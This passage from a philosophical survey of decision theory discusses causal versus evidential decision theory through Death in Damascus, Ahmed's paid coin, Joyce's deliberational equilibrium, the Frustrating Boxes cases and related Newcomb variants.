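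*Cheating Death in Damascus* lets Death foresee the mental coin because in the story he is a perfect or nearly perfect predictor. The later version adds that he could not be one if people could escape him by randomizing in their heads. The point has some force, because he would then mispredict about half of the people who deliberate as Skyrms describes. But a defender of the mixed-acts reply could say that Death's record as a predictor comes from people who don't deliberate that way.

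In Random Coin, going to one of the two cities is always worth at least 500 by CDT's formula, while buying the coin is worth 499. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even a committed causal decision theorist would refuse to buy. Their arithmetic is the same as in Ahmed's version, but they also explicitly stipulate that no free method of choosing can escape Death.

They use the case to argue for functional decision theory, on which an agent should consider what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different result. Death's forecast depends on that procedure even though her act doesn't cause the forecast. If the procedure yields Aleppo, Death is in Aleppo and she gets nothing. If it yields the coin, she gets 499 on average, so she should buy. EDT also recommends buying, but they think it does so for the wrong reason, because its recommendations also depend on correlations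 they consider spurious. They acknowledge that their theory still lacks a full account of what would be true if a fixed procedure had given a different result.

### How Death could know

Lu doubts that the traveller could coherently believe what the stipulation requires. When the traveller finishes deliberating, she still cannot know which city she will go to. Lu asks how Death could have predicted what the traveller can't predict herself, and considers two answers.

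On what Lu calls the regression hypothesis, Death fits many statistical models to the agent's past behaviour and uses the best one. Lu objects that past behaviour is a poor guide to a situation the agent has never faced. Even if she has gone to Aleppo every Monday of her life, meeting Death on a Sunday changes what she may do next. Earlier meetings with Death could not supply the missing data either, because she would probably have died if there had been any, and if she had survived many of them, she would have no reason to think him a good predictor.

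This objection works against a forecaster who has only the traveller's own history. Death could also have learned from other people. Suppose that people who are torn between two cities tend to choose the one they heard mentioned first. If the traveller was unaware of this tendency, Death could use it to predict her choice better than chance, which is enough if the fee is small. His record with other people could also give her a reason to trust his predictions, as the evil genius's record with thousands of other players does in Gallow's version of Newcomb's problem.

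Under the simulation hypothesis, Death also knows her beliefs and desires, and he predicts her choice by reproducing her reasoning. Lu replies that he could follow her reasoning only to the point where she is evenly undecided. Her final act looks random from her own perspective, so he could not predict it even by simulating her deliberation perfectly.

An outcome can look random to one person and be predictable to another. A user may see no pattern in the output of a pseudo-random number generator, but anyone who knows the program and its starting value can reproduce it. The traveller's tie-break could likewise depend on which of two signals in her brain arrives first, through a deterministic process that she can't observe by introspection. A simulation of her whole brain would include that process, although a simulation of her reasoning alone would not. She could coherently believe that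 something already determines where she will go, and that Death knows what it is but she doesn't. She has to be ignorant of it, because if she knew how the tie would break, she would prefer the other city and there would be no tie.

A hidden deterministic tie-break therefore answers Lu's objection, but only under strong assumptions about the traveller's world. Death wrote his book weeks ago, so he must also have foreseen everything that would affect her brain in the meantime. Some events in this world, such as the toss of the merchant's coin, are indeterministic. If the processes in her brain that break ties are too, Death can't foresee her choice and the free mixture is again worth 5. The same is true if she can consult some other indeterministic event for free, such as the next click of a Geiger counter. Ahmed has to stipulate that she can get indeterministic chance only from the merchant.

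That world is odd but coherent, and Lu concedes that the two hypotheses don't exhaust the possibilities. Lu also maintains that the traveller should refuse the coin even if Death can foresee the tie-break and she has no free way to randomize.

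## Whether refusing the coin is defensible without free mixed acts

James Joyce gave the fullest defence of refusing the coin in an essay for *Newcomb's Problem* (2018). He says that the traveller should deliberate until the two cities tie and then go to one of them without paying the merchant. His defence does not assume that she can randomize for free, or that Death can't foresee how she breaks ties.

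### Why Joyce does not rely on mixed acts

In his 2009 talk *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce set out his doubts about mixed acts under the heading "Mixed Acts: No Panacea". His example was Murder Lesion, a case Andy Egan published in 2007. You can shoot a king whose death would bring a golden age, but if you shoot and miss, he will have you tortured. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and refraining is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes their hands tremble, so that they always miss.

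Your credence that you have the lesion starts at 0.3, which makes shooting worth 4. If you decide to shoot, that credence rises to 0.75 and shooting is worth −5. If you decide to refrain, it falls to 0.125 and shooting is worth 7.5, so neither act is ratifiable.

Suppose you can use a chance device that makes you shoot with probability q. If the device works independently of the lesion, deciding to use it isn't evidence about whether you have the lesion. Shooting is still worth 4 and the mixture is worth 4q, so the mixture isn't ratifiable either. In Death in Damascus, the fair mixture is ratifiable only because Harper also assumes that an agent who chooses it will think Death is equally likely to be in either city.

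Joyce also points out that a decision problem may include penalties for randomizing, and that people can often ignore the result of a chance device. A traveller who tossed a penny and then ignored the result would again be choosing a city directly, which Death can foresee. But Joyce's main complaint is that a focus on mixed acts "obscures what is really going on".

### Deliberating and then picking

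On Joyce's account, CDT tells people how to evaluate their acts at each moment, but they shouldn't always act on that evaluation immediately. They should wait until it reflects all the available evidence about what their acts would cause and is consistent with their confidence that they will do what they rank highest.

A traveller who is 70% confident that Death is in Damascus ranks Aleppo above Damascus. If she expects to do what she ranks highest, she should expect to go to Aleppo, and then she can't remain 70% confident that Death is in Damascus. She can expect to do what she ranks highest and still keep her confidence about where Death is only at the deliberational equilibrium, where the cities tie.

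She then has to pick, which is Joyce's word for selecting one of several equally good acts without responding to differences in utility. Gallow quotes Joyce's remark that picking is "inherently arational". As she inclines towards Aleppo, she will start to think that Damascus is better. But she has stopped choosing on the basis of utilities, so she doesn't go back to deliberating.

Joyce argues that the traveller should not pay for the coin because it offers her nothing new at this point. She is 50% confident that going to Aleppo would certainly save her and 50% confident that it would certainly kill her, and the same is true of Damascus. If she buys the coin, she is certain that she has a 50% chance of surviving. Her estimate of her chance of survival is one half in all three cases. Ahmed's later reply, *Frustration and Delay*, quotes Joyce's conclusion that buying would be "paying for what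 you already take yourself to have".

*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) defends the same view. Compared with going to Aleppo, tossing the coin lowers the chance of dying from 1 to 1/2 if Death is in Aleppo, but raises it from 0 to 1/2 if he is in Damascus. At equilibrium, the agent thinks the two cases are equally likely.

Someone who refuses the coin will regret her pick, because once she sees which way she is riding, she will expect to meet Death there. Joyce accepted this in 2009 and saw nothing wrong with it when no act is ratifiable. He argued that if a person's way of picking is merely correlated with the state of the world, perhaps through a common cause, the evidence her pick gives about that state is irrelevant to what she should do. Death's book seems to fit this description, because the facts about her that he used may explain both his entry and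 her pick, without the entry causing the pick. Joyce can therefore grant that Death foresees the pick and still deny that she has a reason to pay for the coin.

### Drinking now and picking later

According to Joyce, people who feel that she should pay are thinking of a different problem. Gallow explains his diagnosis using the two vials and the evil genius who predicts with 60% reliability. In the three-way choice, the victim can drink from the left vial, drink from the right vial or pay for a coin toss, and CDT forbids paying. In the two-stage choice, she first decides only whether to pay for the toss, and if she refuses, she picks a vial later. Here CDT recommends paying if the fee is small enough.

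The difference arises because CDT does not treat a future act as a present option. *Frustration and Delay* quotes Joyce as writing that "CDT assesses future acts using their current news values", as it assesses anything else outside the agent's present control. The victim should therefore take into account that her later picks tend to go badly.

The table below shows how this works for a victim who is evenly undecided between the vials. Survival is worth 10, and each row pairs a possible location of the poison with the vial she would pick.

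| Poison | Her pick | Credence | Drink left | Drink right | Pay for toss | Pick later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 5 − Δ | 0 |
| Left | Right | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 5 − Δ | 10 |
| Right | Left | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 5 − Δ | 10 |
| Right | Right | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 5 − Δ | 0 |
| **Expected utility** | | | **5** | **5** | **5 − Δ** | **4** |

Drinking from either vial is worth 5, because each is equally likely to hold the poison. A later pick is worth 4, because she survives only in the two middle rows, whose total credence is 0.4. CDT therefore recommends paying any fee below 1 in the two-stage choice, and 1 is also the most that EDT would pay in the three-way choice.

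Joyce's diagnosis is somewhat plausible, because the natural argument for the toss is that it raises the chance of survival from 40% to 50%, and in the table only the later pick has a 40% chance. But people could also get the 40% figure by asking how likely they are to survive given that they drink from the left vial. That is how EDT evaluates a present act, and the diagnosis does not show that evaluating it this way is a mistake.

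### Gallow's objection

Gallow doubts the diagnosis but gives more weight to another objection, that Joyce has no good reason to treat the two choices differently. In the three-way choice, the agent's rational deliberation ends in a tie, and the picking process then takes over. While she is deliberating, her pick still lies in the future, as it does in the two-stage choice, and it is just as likely to lead her to the poison. If she should count this against picking in the two-stage choice, Gallow can't see why she should ignore it in the three-way choice.

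The objection shows how strange Joyce's advice would sound to the victim. He tells her to pick a vial. She replies that picking isn't one of her options and that, if it were, she ought to avoid it, since it has a 60% chance of killing her. Joyce has to agree with both points. He can say only that drinking from the left vial and drinking from the right vial are both permissible options, and that picking will lead her to one of them.

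A causalist's best answer is that the victim gives up different things in the two choices. If she pays for the toss in the three-way choice, she gives up both vials, including the one she would not have picked, which is 60% likely to be safe. In the two-stage choice, she gives up only her later pick, which is 40% likely to be safe. CDT compares the toss with the acts available to her now, whether or not she is likely to perform the better one.

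This answer makes Joyce's two verdicts consistent, but the victim can't use the advantage it describes. She can't set out to drink from the vial she won't pick, because whichever vial she drinks from is the one she picked. In Newcomb's problem, someone who follows CDT can identify the better act and perform it. The victim knows one of the vials is better than the toss, but if she tries to act on that knowledge, she will probably drink the poison.

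### Turning down free money

In *Frustration and Delay*, Ahmed raises a similar objection without a coin. You can take box A now, take box B now, or accept $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. One box contains $1 million and the other is empty. Five minutes ago, a brain scan indicated which box you would eventually take, and the experimenters put the million in the other one. Accepting the $1,000 neither affects which box you end up with nor provides evidence about it.

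Let c be the chance that you will end up with the box that the scan indicated. If you accept the $1,000, your later choice is a future event, and CDT values the whole arrangement at

1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − c).

With c = 0.99, that is $11,000. The values of taking A now and taking B now add up to $1 million, so at least one is worth $500,000 or more. Under CDT, you should therefore turn down the $1,000 and take a box immediately whenever c is above 0.501. Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't help, since at any equilibrium you are certain you will refuse the money.

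Ahmed argues that Joyce's reply about paying for what you already have doesn't work here. If you think the million is equally likely to be in either box, each box gives you an even chance of getting it, both now and in five minutes. By Joyce's own standard, you could have the same gamble plus $1,000.

A causalist can point out that you can't bind yourself now to take a particular box later, so waiting means giving up control over which box you take. That explains CDT's verdict, but it is hard to see what the control is worth when the case guarantees that you will take the same box whether or not you wait. This result damages Joyce's position more than refusing the merchant's coin does, because the traveller who refuses at least saves the fee, while the follower of CDT in this case gives up $1,000 and gets nothing for it.

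### Penalty kicks and expensive coins

Lu offers a different explanation for the intuition in favour of buying the coin, attributing it to confusion about when Death makes his prediction. Suppose you are taking a penalty kick against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots by watching the kicker's face and muscles. Your coach has given you a gadget that randomizes the kick's direction with an electric shock, which leaves a small scar. Using it as you strike the ball gives you an even chance of scoring. CDT recommends the gadget because it deprives the goalkeeper of information he has yet to use.

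Now suppose the goalkeeper makes his prediction when you step onto the pitch, then closes his eyes, and still saves 99% of penalties. Lu thinks the gadget would then leave you with a scar and no benefit. Ahmed's case resembles this one, since Death has already written his book, but Lu suspects readers respond as if Death were still watching.

Some readers may well make this mistake, but the example won't persuade anyone who understands the timing and would still buy the coin. If the goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary kicks with his eyes closed and can't foresee the gadget's effect, players who use the gadget score on half their kicks, while other players score on 1% of theirs. An evidential decision theorist would use the gadget for the same reason that she would buy the coin. The two sides would therefore disagree about whether a player gains anything in return for the scar, just as they disagree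 about the coin.

Schwarz's variant in *Dicing with death* tests the intuition with a larger sacrifice, since the traveller must give the merchant her arms in exchange for the coin. Suppose her arms are worth 4 on a scale where her life is worth 10. If Death is infallible, EDT values the coin at 1 and each city at 0, so it recommends giving up her arms. But once she is sure she will do so, CDT values going straight to Aleppo at 5.

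Asking the traveller to give up an arm for the coin, rather than a dollar, makes it more vivid that buying the coin is unratifiable. It does less to show that buying it is irrational, because a traveller who refused the coin for this reason and rode to Aleppo would almost certainly die there. People agree to amputations to save their lives, and someone who finds the coin worth a dollar may find it worth an arm. A causalist will answer that an amputation improves a patient's prospects by affecting the disease, whereas nothing the traveller gives up can affect where Death is. Even Schwarz's suggestion that no option is rational does not justify going to either city.

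### Frustrating Boxes

Lu concedes that causal decision theorists will fare badly if the case is genuine and free mixing is unavailable, but blames the situation Death has put them in. Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, another review of the 2018 collection, offers a case that makes it hard to blame the situation. In Frustrating Boxes, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope that contains $40. One of the boxes contains $100 and the other is empty. If a reliable predictor expected her to take one box, he put the $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he tossed a fair coin to choose the box.

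At Joyce's equilibrium, the agent thinks each box equally likely to contain the $100, so each is worth $50. CDT permits her to take either box and forbids her to take the envelope. Spencer reports a strong intuition that this is exactly backwards. People who take the envelope always get $40, while people who take a box almost always get nothing.

Causalists usually answer such comparisons, as they do in Newcomb's problem, by saying that the groups had different opportunities. Spencer controls for two kinds of opportunity, which he takes from Ahmed. An agent has a causal opportunity to get a prize if her action gets her the prize, or if acting differently would have given her a real chance of it. She has an evidential opportunity if her confidence that she will get the prize depends on what she currently intends to do. In Frustrating Boxes, everyone has the same opportunities of both kinds,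 but those who take the envelope still do better.

A causalist could compare only people for whom the $100 is in the same box. If it is in A, those who take A get $100 and those who take the envelope get $40. Wherever the money is, one of the boxes pays more than the envelope, just as one of the cities is better than the merchant's coin wherever Death is. But no agent knows which box holds the money, and those who try to pick it usually pick the empty one. The success argument is therefore stronger here than in Newcomb's problem, although it still relies on averages that a causalist may refuse to use as a guide to individual choice.

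Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, try to explain why CDT goes wrong in such cases. They describe a similar case, the Frustrater, in which each box contains $50 if the predictor expects the agent to take the envelope. In their view, maximizing a quantity can guide a choice only if the agent could know both which option she will choose and that it has the highest value. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can know both, but someone who takes box A in the Frustrater can't, because B looks better once she knows that she will take A. They say that nothing has guided a choice that surprises the agent herself, as a pick at Joyce's equilibrium would. Joyce could answer that deliberation has guided her as far as the tie and that nothing remains to guide her between equally good acts.

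### Mixing, risk and the envelope

The mixed-acts reply would also work in Frustrating Boxes if the agent could toss a coin for free and the predictor couldn't foresee the result. She would get the $100 half the time, so the toss would be worth $50, and even EDT would rank it above the envelope. But if the predictor could foresee the result with 99% accuracy, people who tossed would average $1. As in Ahmed's case, a defender of the reply has to show that the predictor can't foresee the result.

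Spencer and Wells rule the reply out by assuming that the agent can't randomize, or that the predictor detects and severely punishes anyone who does. A penalty on all randomizing would spoil Ahmed's example, because it would also apply to the coin, but it doesn't affect the envelope in theirs. A critic of CDT can therefore block free mixing in their example without assuming that the predictor can foresee the outcome of one coin but not another.

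Solomon offers causalists another explanation for the envelope's appeal, that it is the safe option. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk-aversion, a person may give a good outcome less weight than its probability. Someone who squares the probability values an even chance of $100 at 0.25 × 100 = $25, and so prefers the $40 envelope. A causalist can accept this preference as rational or dismiss it as a familiar kind of mistake about risk.

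Solomon points out that risk-aversion does not explain paying for the coin in Ahmed's case, although Joyce treats that case as equivalent to the Frustrater. The coin and both cities offer an even chance of survival at equilibrium, so even a very risk-averse traveller has no reason to pay. Risk-aversion also does not fully account for choosing the envelope in the Frustrater. If the envelope contained only $20, the agent in this example would prefer a box, although people who took boxes would still average $1 against a 99% reliable predictor. Solomon argues that anyone who recommends the envelope regardless of the agent's attitude to risk must be relying on the evidential probabilities that causalists reject.

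### Paying to avoid one's own choice

In *Frustration and Delay*, CDT recommends refusing free money to avoid a later choice. Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* describes an agent who avoids a later choice even though she could make it perfectly safe. She can enter one room and get $35, or enter another, where she faces the Frustrater and could take an envelope containing $40. If she knows that she always follows CDT, she expects to take a box instead of the envelope, and the box will probably be empty. CDT therefore recommends the first room.

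Spencer argues that a rational agent would always prefer a decision that guarantees her $40 to one that forces her to accept $35. He thinks the agent is right to enter the first room, because this protects her from what she would do in the second, and that her mistake is her disposition to take a box there. If she could commit now to entering the second room and taking a particular box, CDT would value at least one such plan at $50 or more. Spencer denies that she can, because all she can choose now is a room.

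People who side with Ahmed and Spencer against Joyce may still want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* shows how hard it is to combine these views. In their case, the agent can take one of two boxes that together hold $200, take an envelope containing $40, or pay $20 for the envelope. One predictor puts the whole $200 in one box if he expects her to take the other, and splits it equally between the boxes if he expects her to take or buy the envelope. A second predictor adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if he expects her to pay.

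Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater seems to have reason to take the free envelope here. But with perfectly reliable predictors, EDT recommends paying for the envelope, CDT recommends taking a box, and no weighted average of their values ranks the free envelope first. Borchert and Spencer show that two newer theories, one by Gallow and one by Spencer, also fail to recommend the free envelope, though both were designed partly to respect the intuitions about Newcomb's problem and the Frustrater.
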